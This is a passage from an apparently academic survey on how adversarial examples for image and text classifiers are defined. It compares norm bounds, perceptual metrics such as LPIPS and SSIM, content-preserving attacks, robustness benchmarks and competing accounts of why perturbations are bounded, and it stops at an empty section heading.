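The new bound makes attacks harder to compute. Under L-infinity, the best small step moves every pixel by the same amount, each in the direction that increases the classifier's error. Under LPIPS, how much changing one pixel adds to the distance depends on the other pixels, because they all affect the activations together. One of the paper's two attacks, Perceptual Projected Gradient Descent (PPGD), approximates the step that raises the error most for a given change in activations. If a step takes the image outside the bound, PPGD moves it back inside and continues.

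The stronger attack, the Lagrangian Perceptual Attack (LPA), searches for the x′ that maximises

error(x′) − λ · max(0, d(x, x′) − ε).

The second term is zero inside the bound, so there the program only tries to increase the classifier's error. Outside the bound, this penalty grows with the distance. The program starts with λ = 0.01 and multiplies it by ten whenever the search ends outside the bound. If five rounds don't produce an image inside the bound, the program moves the last one back within it.

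Their defence, Perceptual Adversarial Training, uses a faster version of LPA to generate examples during training and teaches the classifier to label them correctly. They tested it on ImageNet-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, against five kinds of attack not used in training: L2, L-infinity, spatial distortion, recolouring and changes to the JPEG compression. An image counted as a success only if the classifier labelled it correctly under all five attacks.

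| Training method | Correct on unmodified images | Withstands all five attacks | Withstands LPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Against L-infinity attacks | 81.7% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Against L2 attacks | 75.3% | 12.3% | 0.5% |
| Perceptual | 72.6% | 32.5% | 2.4% |

The middle column is good evidence that the perceptual bound covers a wider range of attacks than either norm. The last column is less encouraging, because LPA uses the paper's own definition of "similar" and still fools the best classifier on nearly every image.

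Laidlaw and colleagues compared the metric with human judgments using the same–different procedure, collecting about 14,000 answers on 2,800 pairs of original and adversarial images. The average LPIPS distance of an attack's images correlated at 0.94 with the proportion of pairs that people called different. Because this result uses averages for whole attacks, it shows that LPIPS can rank attacks by visibility, but its predictions for single images could be much less accurate.

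### Attacks that use SSIM

Hameed and György (2021), in *Perceptually Constrained Adversarial Attacks*, measured closeness in appearance with the structural similarity index (SSIM). Their method looks for an image that the classifier gets wrong while keeping its SSIM with the original above a minimum. Because SSIM is awkward to optimise directly, they split it into a luminance part and a combined contrast and structure part, and set a minimum for each.

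One of their examples is a handwritten 3 that they altered with two attacks. An older norm-based attack produced an image with an L2 distance of 2.69, an L-infinity distance of 1.0 and an SSIM of 0.39. Their own attack produced nearly the same distances, 2.67 and 0.99, but an SSIM of 0.58. They say the older attack nearly destroyed the digit, while a person could easily read the one altered by their attack. On CIFAR-10, their attack fooled three defended classifiers on every image when they set no minimum for the final SSIM.

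Hameed and György also informally inspected images at different SSIM values. At about 0.7, they could still recognise what the small photographs showed, but even at 0.95 or more, the changes were "not truly imperceptible". Their inspection suggests that hiding a change requires a far higher SSIM than preserving content.

Nafi, Rahaman and colleagues (2025), in *DASH*, combined ten existing attacks, most of them designed around norms. At each stage, DASH runs all ten on the image and takes a weighted average of the results, which becomes the input to the next stage. The program learns the weights by minimising

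1.3 · (confidence in the correct label) + (1 − SSIM).

Nafi and colleagues explain that an image can't be clipped to an exact SSIM limit, so the attack balances SSIM against success instead. The balance favours success. If the classifier's confidence in the correct label falls from 0.9 to 0.1, the first term drops by 1.04, which would outweigh a fall in SSIM from 1 to 0. The component attacks help to prevent such damage, since those that use L-infinity have a bound of 7/255.

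Against one defended CIFAR-100 classifier, DASH had an average success rate of 99.77% with an SSIM of 0.944. AdvAD, a recent attack designed to be hard to see, averaged 79.14% with an SSIM of 0.832. These averages cover the classifier alone and behind four filters meant to clean the image. Without the filters, Carlini and Wagner's L2-norm attack from 2016 also succeeded every time, and its images were as close to the originals as DASH's by SSIM (0.944). DASH's advantage over it came from succeeding more often against the filters.

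Nafi and colleagues use SSIM, LPIPS and a third metric to measure what they call imperceptibility. Their scores support the claim that the altered images are close to the originals, but an SSIM of 0.944 can't establish that nobody would notice the change, because Hameed and György could see changes in small photographs with higher scores.

### Fooling the metric

LPIPS depends on a neural network, so adversarial examples may fool it too. An attacker could look for a change that is obvious to people but barely affects the network's activations, and the LPIPS distance would then be small. An invisible change could also produce a large distance, and the definition would then exclude an attack that it should cover.

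Laidlaw and colleagues used a separate network for the metric when testing their defences. The attacker then has to deal with two networks at once, but the problem remains because the attacker can calculate gradients for both.

Several groups have tried to make the metrics themselves robust. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) describes two earlier attempts. R-LPIPS is a version of LPIPS that resists norm-bounded attacks in experiments, and LipSim has a mathematical guarantee against perturbations below a certain L2 size. The 2025 paper starts from CLIP, a network that learns to match pictures with captions, and trains it to resist attacks. The resulting metrics outperformed both R-LPIPS and LipSim. With further training on which-is-closer judgements, they came close to DreamSim, a leading non-robust metric.

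This is progress on one of the two errors. A guarantee against small L2 changes ensures that an attacker can't greatly alter the score with a tiny perturbation. But a large, visible change could still receive a small distance, and an attacker would exploit this error under a perceptual bound. The guarantee also relies on a pixel norm, which perceptual metrics were supposed to replace.

Accuracy on ordinary distortions has improved as well. *JLD* (2026) tests a new metric on 387,603 comparisons between distorted versions of the same photograph, using only pairs for which people's average ratings clearly differed. JLD agreed with people in 93.3% of comparisons. DISTS, an earlier metric that builds on LPIPS, reached 93.0%; *Evaluating Perceptual Distance Models by Fitting Binomial Distributions to Two-Alternative Forced Choice* (2024) explains that it adds a measure of texture. A version of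 LPIPS reached 82.9% and SSIM 78.4%, slightly below the 81.2% of a simple measure based on squared pixel error. These percentages are higher than those of Zhang and colleagues partly because the test leaves out close calls. The test also uses standard distortions, which were not optimised to cause errors in a metric, so a high score isn't evidence that a metric resists attack.

### Where to put the threshold

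A definition based on closeness needs a threshold, and judgements about which of two images is closer to an original can't be used to set one. Squaring every LPIPS distance would leave the ranking of image pairs the same but change what a threshold of 0.5 means. For example, the version of LPIPS in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* has equal weights and takes a square root at the end, so its bound of 0.5 corresponds to 0.25 in Zhang and colleagues' formula with equal weights. The distances also depend on the network, and in the study those from AlexNet are about twice as large as those from ResNet-50.

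Researchers can set the threshold with a same–different test, but the answer depends on how the attacker uses the allowance. Laidlaw and colleagues' data include both of their attacks at three LPIPS bounds:

| LPIPS bound | PPGD pairs called "different" | LPA pairs called "different" |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 7% | 14% |
| 0.5 | 9% | 27% |
| 1.0 | 25% | 45% |

Participants also called 4.1% of identical pairs "different". If we assume that they called pairs "different" at this same rate whenever they didn't notice a change, they noticed about 5% of the PPGD changes and 24% of the LPA changes at a bound of 0.5. The gap may arise partly because LPA uses more of the allowed distance and partly because it finds changes whose visibility the metric underestimates. The paper calls LPA at this bound "imperceptible", which is too strong for changes that people noticed about a quarter of the time after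 seeing each image for only one second.

One reply is that researchers can solve this problem by calibrating the bound with more data. They could use the strongest attack available to generate images at several bounds, show them to people, and choose the bound at which people notice the change no more often than a stated rate. This is reasonable, but the result would hold only for that attack, kind of image and set of viewing conditions. Laidlaw and colleagues acknowledge that the true threshold may vary from one image to the next.

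A single distance also doesn't show how much people disagree. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Linear Prediction as a Perceptual Metric* (2023) observes that methods of this kind largely fail to account for perceptual uncertainty. A pair of images that everyone finds moderately alike could get the same score as a pair that half the viewers can't tell apart and the other half distinguish at once.

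### When one detail decides the class

SSIM and LPIPS average over the image, so they work badly for tasks such as finding the faint spot in Balli and colleagues' X-ray scans. Suppose the windows around that spot make up 1% of the image. If an attacker erases the spot and those windows score 0 while the rest score 1, the overall SSIM is still 0.99. That is higher than all the thresholds above, even though the correct answer has changed from "present" to "absent".

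Wang and colleagues mention giving some regions more weight than others as a possible remedy, but the researcher would need to know in advance which region decides the label, and that depends on the task. LPIPS might do better because its network was trained to classify objects and may respond strongly to details that matter for the classes it was trained on. The human data used to set its weights don't help here, because Zhang and colleagues chose small patches partly to reduce the influence of high-level meaning on people's answers.

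Metrics are more useful when the damage is widespread. Hameed and György found that L-infinity attacks of 20/255 on CIFAR-10 made some pictures of airplanes and deer look like a frog, a dog or a bird. These pictures had low SSIM scores, and versions chosen for an SSIM above 0.7 were much more recognisable.

Someone who defines "similar" as close in appearance can accept all this and add the condition that the correct label must stay the same. The scan without its spot would still be close to the original, but a classifier that answered "absent" would be correct, so the scan would not count as an adversarial example.

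## The view that similar means having the same content

If a definition already requires the correct label to stay the same, it is less obvious why the two images must also look alike. A classifier is meant to report what an input contains, so the correct label depends only on the content. If an edit doesn't change the content, the classifier's answer should stay the same, whether the edit is invisible or covers half the picture.

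On this view, the usual definition requires a small perturbation for convenience. Peng, Zheng and Zhang (2018), in *Structure-Preserving Transformation*, call it "not a necessity". An attacker can't be sure of a new image's correct label until people have looked at the image, so researchers keep it close to a labeled image and assume that both have the same label.

In *Semantic Adversarial Examples*, Hosseini and Poovendran (2018) look for an image x* such that Ω(x*) = Ω(x) and F(x*) ≠ F(x), where Ω is human vision and F is the classifier. They add that an ordinary photograph the classifier gets wrong is an adversarial example with zero perturbation. Their formula excludes this case, because with zero perturbation x* = x, and F can't give two answers to the same image. But the remark fits the view that similar means having the same content, since on that view it doesn't matter how an image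 was made if its content is clear and the classifier gets it wrong.

### A particular content and a kind of content

Gilmer and colleagues distinguish two content requirements. For a *content-preserving perturbation*, the attacker receives a random starting point and may change it in any way that keeps its content. A pirated stream of a boxing match, for example, must still show that match. For a *content-constrained input*, the attacker needs no starting point and can make anything with the required kind of content. If the content must be a cat, the attacker can use any cat. This category also covers content that nobody looks at, such as the harmful function of a malicious program.

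Strictly speaking, only the content-preserving requirement concerns similarity, because it compares two inputs. How much the two requirements differ in practice depends on how narrowly the content is specified. If the image only has to show a cat, an attacker who may make any other change can turn the starting photograph into a picture of any other cat, so both requirements allow the same images. If it has to show the same cat, the attacker has far fewer options.

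Zhang, McDonagh and colleagues (2025), in *Concept-based Adversarial Attack*, let the user choose how narrow the content is. Their attack draws images from

p_adv(x) ∝ p_vic(x) · p_dis(x),

where p_vic is high for images that the classifier gives the attacker's chosen wrong label, and p_dis is high for images that fit the concept. If p_dis is a bell curve centred on one photograph, this is an ordinary attack that penalises squared L2 distance. They replace the bell curve with an image generator trained on several pictures of one long-eared corgi, and the attack then produces the same dog in new poses and places.

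They describe concepts as "abstract and subjective", and their examples range from one particular puppy to corgis in general. The generator only approximates the concept, so some of its images may not preserve it. They say a person can pick out the images that do when the batch is small, but they use an automatic selection rule for large batches.

### Changing a digit's background

Gilmer and colleagues tested the content-preserving requirement on MNIST digits. They used the same defence they had tested with lines, which had withstood many attacks using L-infinity changes of up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. Their second attack changed only the background, with no limit on the size of the change.

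The foreground was every pixel within two steps of a pixel brighter than 0.7, counting steps up, down, left and right. A single bright pixel therefore meant that the attack couldn't change that pixel or 12 of its neighbours. The attack could give the remaining pixels, the background, any value, and it reduced the defended classifier's accuracy to 0%.

A rough calculation shows how far these images are from the originals. Suppose the foreground takes up 250 of a digit's 784 pixels, and the attack changes the other 534 from black to medium grey (0.5). The perturbation then has these sizes:

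- L0: 534. That is more than enough pixels to erase one digit and draw another.
- L2: 0.5 × √534 ≈ 11.6. The closest 4 and 9 that Goodfellow found were only 2.83 apart.
- L-infinity: 0.5. A bound this large would let an attacker turn every digit into the same plain grey square.

Any norm bound wide enough to include this attack would also include images of other digits, and a classifier that gives every image within the bound the same label would get those wrong. The altered digit keeps its class because of where the changes are, which a norm doesn't measure. Gilmer and colleagues conclude that better defences against norm-bounded attacks are unlikely to stop this attack.

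Their line attack needed even less skill and took a median of six tries. If every line had the same independent chance of causing an error, that chance would be about 11%, since 0.89⁶ ≈ 0.5.

Neither rule guarantees that the content stays the same. The background rule would let an attacker write a second digit in an empty corner, and a line near the top of a 1 can make it look like a 7. Gilmer and colleagues describe their definition of the background as a heuristic made for MNIST, and suggest that an attacker working on other pictures could mark the background by hand.

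Peng and colleagues used a different rule, in which pixels that start with the same grey level must end with the same grey level. Their attack changes the brightness of the whole image, so a white 7 on black might become a dark grey 7 on light grey. The attack has only about ten adjustable numbers, but it reduced the accuracy of a classifier with the same kind of defence from 88.79% to 9.79%, which is about what a program would score by giving the same answer for every digit. This rule has a gap too, because it would allow black to become a grey level of 0.50 and white to become 0.51, which would make the digit unreadable. Peng and colleagues added a penalty to discourage extreme transformations.

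### Rotations, colours and fog

Shifting an image slightly can be a large perturbation under a norm. In a checkerboard of single black and white pixels, for example, a one-pixel shift reverses almost every value, which is the largest change possible under L-infinity. Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) point out in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* that images can look alike without being close under a norm, although those that are close do look alike.

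They allowed rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of up to about 10% of the image's size in each direction. For each image, they tried 31 angles and five shifts along each axis, or 775 combinations, and counted the classifier as correct only if it classified the image correctly under all of them. Hosseini and Poovendran tested colour changes in a similar way. They shifted every pixel's hue by the same amount around the colour wheel, strengthened or weakened all the colours by a fixed amount, and left the brightness component unchanged. They tried up to 1,000 random shifts per image.

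| Change | Classifier | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation and shift | MNIST, ordinary training | 99% | 26% |
| Rotation and shift | CIFAR-10, ordinary training | 93% | 3% |
| Rotation and shift | ImageNet, ordinary training | 76% | 31% |
| Colour | CIFAR-10, ordinary training | 93.6% | 5.7% |
| Colour | CIFAR-10, trained against L-infinity attacks | 87.3% | 8.4% |
| Colour | CIFAR-10, trained on colour shifts | 89.9% | 69.1% |

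The last two rows show that training against small pixel changes gave almost no protection against recolouring, while training on recoloured images helped a lot. Engstrom and colleagues also found that making a model robust to pixel changes doesn't make it robust to rotation.

These figures describe the worst case, and a classifier can do well on random changes but badly on chosen ones. *Lost in Translation* (2024) separates *consistency*, how often the answer stays the same after a random shift, from *adversarial robustness*, where an adversary picks the shift. If ten shifts are possible and each image fails on exactly one, consistency is 90% and adversarial robustness is zero. Modern networks still struggled when the paper used realistic shifts, where a column of pixels disappears at one edge and a new one appears at the other, as if the camera had turned slightly.

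Newer models that take both images and text have related problems. *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?* (2026) examines the written reasoning of Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025, on characters rotated by 90 degrees. With a familiar "C", the model identified the letter before confirming the rotation. With unfamiliar Gujarati characters, it analysed the shapes and performed worse, so its success with the "C" may have depended on already knowing the letter. *Bias Detection and Rotation-Robustness Mitigation in Vision-Language Models and Generative Image Models* (2026) gives examples in which Gemma 3, another Google model, described a young man as female after his photograph was turned on its side. These individual cases don't show how common the error is.

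Weather changes an image more than a small rotation does. Machiraju and Balasubramanian require task-perceptual similarity rather than visual similarity. They trained an image generator to add fog to sunny road scenes that would change a steering program's output by at least 0.5 radians, or about 29 degrees. The foggy images scored about 0.5 to 0.6 on SSIM against the originals, so they were not close in appearance by that measure. Two steering programs changed their angle by an average of 1.81 and 1.88 radians, both more than a right angle. After the programs were trained on foggy images, the average changes fell to 0.17 and 0.2 radians.

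Machiraju and Balasubramanian assume that a person would steer the same way with or without the fog. The ten people in their study judged the quality and realism of the fog, not which way to turn. The assumption is plausible for light fog but doubtful if the fog hides the bend in the road.

### Images without an original

Song, Kushman and colleagues (2018), in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, do without the starting point. They define an unrestricted adversarial example as any image x for which

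o(x) ≠ f(x),

where f is the classifier and o is an "oracle" that gives the correct label, in practice a group of people. The oracle covers only images that look realistic to people, which excludes meaningless noise. Every norm-bounded adversarial example also meets this definition.

To find such images, they trained a generator that draws a requested digit from a list of random numbers, and searched for lists that produced a digit the classifier got wrong. A second network, trained along with the generator, helped keep the drawing recognisable as the requested digit. Five paid workers then labelled each image, with an option for images that showed no digit, and the majority label was used. On ordinary MNIST digits, the majority label was right 99.6% of the time.

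One of the classifiers that Song and colleagues attacked had a mathematical guarantee that no L-infinity change of up to 0.1 could fool it on more than 5.8% of images. They made 1,000 images per digit that this classifier got wrong, and people accepted 88.8% of these images as the intended digit. The guarantee still holds, as Song and colleagues acknowledge, because it did not cover images generated from scratch.

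The workers were needed because the generator often failed to draw what Song and colleagues requested. For the digit 1, people accepted only 57.3% of the images. Without human labels, the other 42.7% would have counted as the classifier's mistakes, although many may not have been 1s. Other generators have done better. For *Fine-grained Synthesis of Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (2019), workers labelled 4,800 generated pictures, mostly of scenes such as rooms and buildings, and 99.2% of the majority votes matched the intended label. A few of the larger changes in style made the picture unrecognisable.

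### Sameness of meaning in text

Researchers who study text usually require an altered passage to keep its meaning. They have less use for indistinguishability because letters and words are separate symbols, which can't be changed by tiny amounts as pixel values can. A reader who compares two versions will usually find any difference, except when the change swaps look-alike characters, such as the Latin and Cyrillic "a".

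A typical attack on a program that sorts film reviews into positive and negative might replace "dull" with "boring" and "film" with "movie" until the answer changes. The attack program can't ask a person about every candidate, so it uses several approximations of sameness of meaning:

- It takes replacements from a dictionary of synonyms, or from words with similar vectors. A word's vector is a list of numbers that a program has learned from the contexts in which the word appears.
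- It requires the same part of speech, so that the sentence stays grammatical.
- It limits the share of words that may change.
- It turns both whole passages into vectors with a trained network and rejects the candidate if they are too far apart.

The usual score for comparing two vectors a and b is the cosine of the angle between them, (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖). The cosine is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction. For (3, 4) and (4, 3) it is 24/25 = 0.96, so the pair would pass a threshold of 0.8.

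A substitution can pass all of these checks and still change the meaning. "Good" and "bad" are the same part of speech and appear in similar contexts, so their vectors can be close. Swapping them changes only one word and may barely change the vector of a long review, but it reverses the reviewer's opinion. Like SSIM on the X-ray scans, the similarity score can stay high when the small detail that decides the label changes.

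A text can also keep its message despite obvious errors. Gilmer and colleagues mention spammers who deliberately misspell the words that filters look for. The recipient notices the misspellings but still understands the advertisement.

### Content depends on the task

Content depends on the task, so two classifiers can require different definitions of "similar" for the same pair of images. If someone edits a photograph of a corgi so that it shows a poodle, a classifier that identifies the animal should still output "dog", but one that identifies the breed should change its output from "corgi" to "poodle".

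A defender of this view can accept that what counts as the same content depends on the task, because every classifier has a task and the definition can refer to it. This works for a fixed list of labels, but it is harder for models that answer any question about an image, because nobody has fixed the task in advance. A recoloured car is still a car, but the answer to "What colour is it?" has changed. Any visible change alters the answer to at least one question, such as "Has anyone edited this picture?"

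Yang, Montague and Liu (2026), in *Semantic Robustness Certification for Vision-Language Models*, deal with this by fixing both the classes and the kind of change. They use text prompts to represent changes in shape, size or style, and calculate how far each change can go with the model's predicted class guaranteed to stay the same. The guarantee applies to the change as the prompts represent it, which may differ from the same change in real photographs. It also doesn't establish that the predicted class should stay the same, since a cup that becomes wider and shallower eventually turns into a bowl, and someone has to decide at what point that happens.

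People will disagree about where that point is. *SCOOTER* handles this disagreement by counting content as preserved if the most common label people give is the same before and after the change. It also limits how much more modified the altered image may look. The content condition alone would allow an image that 95% of people call a dog to become one that 40% call a dog, 35% a wolf and 25% a fox, because "dog" is still the most common label even though most people no longer give it. The definition assumes exactly one correct label for the original image, but not for the altered one.

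Gilmer and colleagues add that there is no obvious function for deciding whether a change preserves content. If a function could always determine whether two images belonged to the same class, the classifier would be unnecessary, because a program could label any new image by comparing it with one labelled example of each class. The best approximations are neural networks such as those behind LPIPS, and adversarial examples may fool these networks too.

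### Labellers, held-out changes and clear cases

The most direct way to judge whether images have the same content is to ask people. This works for checking finished attacks but not at every step of training, and it is expensive. To test one defence, Song and colleagues collected five labels for each of 10,000 images, or 50,000 labels in total.

Gilmer and colleagues suggest a test that takes less human work than judging every image. Researchers would agree on several families of changes that preserve content, such as lines, new backgrounds and rotations, then train the classifier on some families and test it on the rest. The results would show whether the classifier had learned to ignore irrelevant changes in general or only the ones it had seen. People would judge each family only once, but they would still have to set limits, since a 6 becomes a 9 if it is rotated far enough. Gilmer and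 colleagues warn that such a test is unlikely to be enough against an intelligent attacker, who can look for a family that nobody thought of.

Brown, Carlini and colleagues (2018), in *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, propose to avoid disputes by using only clear cases. They designed a contest in which attackers may submit any image that is unmistakably a bird or a bicycle. The attacker wins if all the human judges choose one label and the classifier confidently chooses the other. The classifier may abstain when unsure, but to enter the contest it must correctly label at least 80% of a set of ordinary pictures.

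Requiring judges to be unanimous is much stricter than requiring a majority. Suppose 70% of people would call a certain image a bird, and five of them judge it independently. A majority would say "bird" about 84% of the time, but all five would say it only 17% of the time. Most images like this would be excluded from the contest, so an attacker could rarely win by exploiting a disagreement between judges.

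The drawback is that the contest doesn't test how a classifier handles unclear images. Song and colleagues made a similar choice when they used digits and faces because the labels for these images were less ambiguous than those of CIFAR-10. A driving system would still have to respond to a pedestrian half hidden by a parked van, even if the judges disagreed about what the picture showed and a contest like this excluded it.

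## What the standard robustness test assumes

Most robustness research avoids the cost of human judges. The standard test gives each altered image the label of the original, so a program can score the classifier's answers. This works only if the alteration leaves the correct label unchanged, which is why the test limits the size of the alteration. Some researchers treat this as a limit on what people can notice. Others say the change can be visible, as long as it is small enough that the correct label stays the same.

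### The test, step by step

1. The tester draws an image x and its correct label y at random, usually from a collection kept apart from the training images.
2. An attack program searches for the most damaging perturbation within a norm bound.
3. The classifier labels the altered image.
4. The program counts an error if the classifier's label differs from y.

Gilmer and colleagues write the search in step 2 as

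δ_adv = arg max L(x + δ, y), over all δ with ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε,

and the final score as

E [ 1( f(x + δ_adv) ≠ y ) ], with (x, y) drawn from p(x, y).

The symbols have these meanings:

- x is the starting point, y is its correct label, and p(x, y) is the distribution from which the tester draws them.
- δ is the perturbation, ‖δ‖ₚ is its size under the chosen norm (such as L2 or L-infinity), and ε is the bound.
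- L is the loss, a number that rises as the classifier's answer gets worse. A common choice is the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label. If that probability falls from 0.9 to 0.1, the loss rises from 0.11 to 2.30.
- "arg max" picks out the δ that makes the loss as large as possible.
- f(x + δ_adv) is the classifier's label for the altered image.
- 1(…) equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false, and E takes the average.

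The score is therefore the share of images on which the attack succeeds. Papers often call it "adversarial robustness", although it is an error rate, so lower is better. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, use the opposite measure, robust accuracy, the share of images that the classifier gets right under every allowed perturbation. They run a public leaderboard of defended classifiers, which *VanillaBench* (2026) calls the most widely used standardised benchmark for adversarial robustness.

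The top CIFAR-10 classifier on the leaderboard in their paper was right on 92.23% of unmodified images and 66.56% of images attacked within an L-infinity bound of 8/255. Out of 10,000 images, it would get 777 wrong with no attack, and the attack would cause another 2,567 errors. The 777 also count as errors under attack, because a perturbation of zero is within any bound. Gilmer and colleagues call it a "test set attack" when an attacker changes nothing and hopes for an image that the classifier already gets wrong.

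The test searches for the worst perturbation of each image, then averages the results over all the images. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) explains why random noise would be a poor substitute for this search. If a system fails once in a billion random tries, a million tries have less than a 0.1% chance of revealing the failure, but an attacker who looks for it may find it quickly.

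The usual search method is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, presented as close to the best that an attack can do with gradients alone. It repeats the step

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL) ).

The gradient ∇ₓL shows which way to move each pixel to increase the loss. The method keeps only the sign of the gradient for each pixel, moves every pixel by the same amount α, and then uses Π to return any pixel that has passed the bound to the bound. With a bound of 0.03 and steps of 0.01, a pixel that starts at 0.50 and is pushed up at every step goes to 0.51, 0.52 and 0.53, then stays there.

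No practical search is certain to find the worst perturbation. An attack may fail because the classifier is robust or because the attack is weak, so measured robust accuracy is an upper limit on the true figure. Gilmer and colleagues count 18 published defences that later work found weaker than first reported. To reduce the risk of overestimating robustness, Croce and colleagues run four attacks in turn, each on the images for which the earlier attacks failed.

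The same search can also train a classifier. Mądry and colleagues choose the classifier's adjustable numbers, θ, to solve

min over θ of E [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ],

where S is the set of allowed perturbations. The inner part attacks the current classifier, and the outer part adjusts the classifier to withstand the attack. Their best classifiers kept more than 89% accuracy on MNIST digits and 46% on CIFAR-10 against the strongest attacks they tried.

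None of these formulas includes a human judgment of the perturbed image. The test reuses x's label, y, for x + δ. Suppose a perturbation within the bound changed a handwritten 4 into an actual 9. The test would still count "4" as the correct answer. If an attacker could do this to 1% of the images, a classifier that read every digit correctly could score at most 99%, and one that scored 100% would be misreading the changed digits. Training against such perturbations would teach a classifier the same mistake.

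### The bound as a limit on what people notice

In 2018, Gilmer and colleagues surveyed papers that propose defences and give security as the reason. Many of these papers did not state the rules for the attacker and defender, so Gilmer and colleagues inferred them from the experiments and informal descriptions. Well over fifty papers used the same rules, in which the attacker receives a random starting point, may add any perturbation with a norm of up to ε, and tries to cause either a particular error or any error.

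They then asked what sort of attacker would face these restrictions. Their list runs from attackers who must keep a change undetectable to attackers who may submit anything. The closest match was the attacker who needs an indistinguishable perturbation, since people can't tell the images apart when the norm is small enough. They still considered it a poor match, because norms are a poor measure of what people see, and they attributed the mismatch to weak motivation for the rules. They also noted that perturbations in more recent work are usually large enough to see. They therefore concluded only that the rules resemble this attacker's situation most closely, not that the images in those papers were indistinguishable from the originals.

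The appeal to human vision was already present in the 2013 paper that introduced the term "adversarial examples". Szegedy and colleagues based their argument on the assumption that "imperceptibly tiny perturbations of a given image do not normally change the underlying class". Here invisibility is the reason for believing that the label stays the same. Their search also suited this idea better than the standard test does, because it had no fixed bound. For an image x and a wrong label l, they looked for the r that would

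minimise ‖r‖₂, subject to f(x + r) = l.

This program is designed to minimize the change. An attack with a fixed bound only has to stay within it, and PGD will normally change many pixels by the full amount allowed. Two attacks on the same classifier can therefore produce changes that differ greatly in visibility, even if both papers call them small perturbations.

Later papers still referred to human vision after they adopted a fixed bound. Mądry and colleagues describe adversarial examples as "almost indistinguishable from natural data" and say they choose the set S to capture perceptual similarity. They call the L-infinity bound a natural notion of an adversarial perturbation and leave more comprehensive notions of perceptual similarity to future research. In *Cost-Sensitive Robustness Against Adversarial Examples*, Zhang and Evans (2018) define an adversarial example as visually indistinguishable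 from a natural one, but say that this depends on human perception and is "hard to define rigorously". They then use an L-infinity bound as "the most popular alternative" and acknowledge that norms do not measure perceptual similarity adequately.

The same reading was still current in 2025. *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (Guo, Qian and colleagues, 2025), a survey of attacks on computer vision, says that most attacks confine perturbations within ε so that they remain "visually imperceptible" and the attack does not raise suspicion. But it also says that the constraint in its general formula, ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, can stand for a limit on each pixel, for minimal visibility or for keeping the content of the image, which are three different requirements.

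### The bound as a way to copy labels

The other account also began early. In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues compared training on adversarial examples to active learning, in which a program chooses new inputs and asks a person to label them. In their version, a simple rule that "copies labels from nearby points" replaces the person. This method, called label propagation, treats a labelled photograph as evidence about every image close to it.

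In his 2018 lecture, Goodfellow argued that the purpose of the bound is to let researchers label new test images. Ideally, they would test a classifier on every possible image, since an attacker doesn't have to send natural ones. They can't, because nobody knows the correct labels, and having people supply them is slow and expensive. Copying labels from nearby images gives researchers at least some new images with known labels. They learn more when they can label a larger region, so ε should be as large as possible without changing the correct class. He called it "a common misconception" that researchers want small perturbations in order to keep them imperceptible.

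Label propagation saves researchers a lot of labeling. The attack depends on the classifier, so each new classifier needs its own altered images, and labels collected for one set can't be reused for the next. Testing 120 classifiers on 10,000 images each, with five people labeling every altered image, would take six million answers. The leaderboard described in *RobustBench* already had more than 120 evaluations.

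Goodfellow wants new tests either to label more points or to model a real attack more closely. A more accurate measure of how alike two pictures look is useful only if it helps with one of these aims. By this standard, SSIM and LPIPS would improve on a norm only if they let researchers extend labels to more points without mistakes.

Other researchers give the same justification for the bound. Carlini and colleagues, a group that includes Goodfellow and Mądry, call x′ a valid adversarial example if D(x, x′) ≤ ε and the classifier misclassifies x′, where D is any measure of distance. They say this definition assumes that small changes under D do not alter the true class. Croce and colleagues write that researchers typically choose the set of perturbations so that every altered image keeps its true label y. Neither statement requires the change to be invisible.

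Goodfellow rejected the imperceptibility reading in a June 2018 lecture, and a month later a survey he co-authored called indistinguishability the closest fit. The two address different questions. The survey covers whether any real attacker would have to obey the rules, while the lecture explains why the rules are convenient for basic research. A test can be useful for measuring classifiers even if no real attacker would accept its restrictions. Gilmer and colleagues also describe label propagation as a way to evaluate a classifier on new points.

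### A definition with no similarity condition

If the bound is part of the test, the definition of an adversarial example doesn't need one. Goodfellow prefers the definition in a 2017 blog post he wrote with colleagues at OpenAI. That definition covers any input that an attacker has "intentionally designed to cause the model to make a mistake". Gilmer and colleagues also adopted it.

Goodfellow gives the example of a photograph he took of an apple in a mesh bag. An advanced vision program tagged it only as "material". He had not altered the image, but he had looked for a strange setting that would fool the program, so the photograph counts as an adversarial example. His family could tell that it was fruit, and "apple" was their best guess, but they weren't certain.

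He also points out that the attacker only has to *intend* a mistake. If the definition required causing the mistake, the error rate on adversarial examples would always be 100%, and nobody could use it to compare defences. Carlini and colleagues do include success in their formal definition, but they avoid this problem by averaging over starting points, some of which have no adversarial example within the bound.

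Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, use the 2017 definition and reject two conditions that they say people commonly read into it:

- *The change must be imperceptible.* If it had to be, nobody could make an adversarial example for a person, because changing how someone classifies a picture means changing what that person perceives.
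- *The model's answer must differ from a person's answer.* This would also rule out adversarial examples for people, since a person's answer can't differ from itself. The standard should be the correct answer. If the task is to say whether a number is prime, there is a correct answer that people in a hurry will often miss.

Both conditions would have made their own attempt to fool people who saw each picture very briefly impossible by definition. That gives them a reason to want a broad definition, but it doesn't weaken the argument. Including "imperceptible" in the definition decides in advance a question that an experiment could answer.

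The correct answer is harder to identify for a picture than for a prime number. Elsayed and colleagues say that an altered image probably no longer corresponds to a photograph of any natural scene, and that it is philosophically difficult to say what such an image really shows. Goodfellow's apple example avoids this problem because he knew what was in the bag. Elsayed and colleagues instead use the label that people gave the unmodified image and assume that small perturbations don't change it. Their definition therefore leaves out similarity, but they still rely on it to decide whether a person or a model has made a mistake.

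### Which account fits what researchers do

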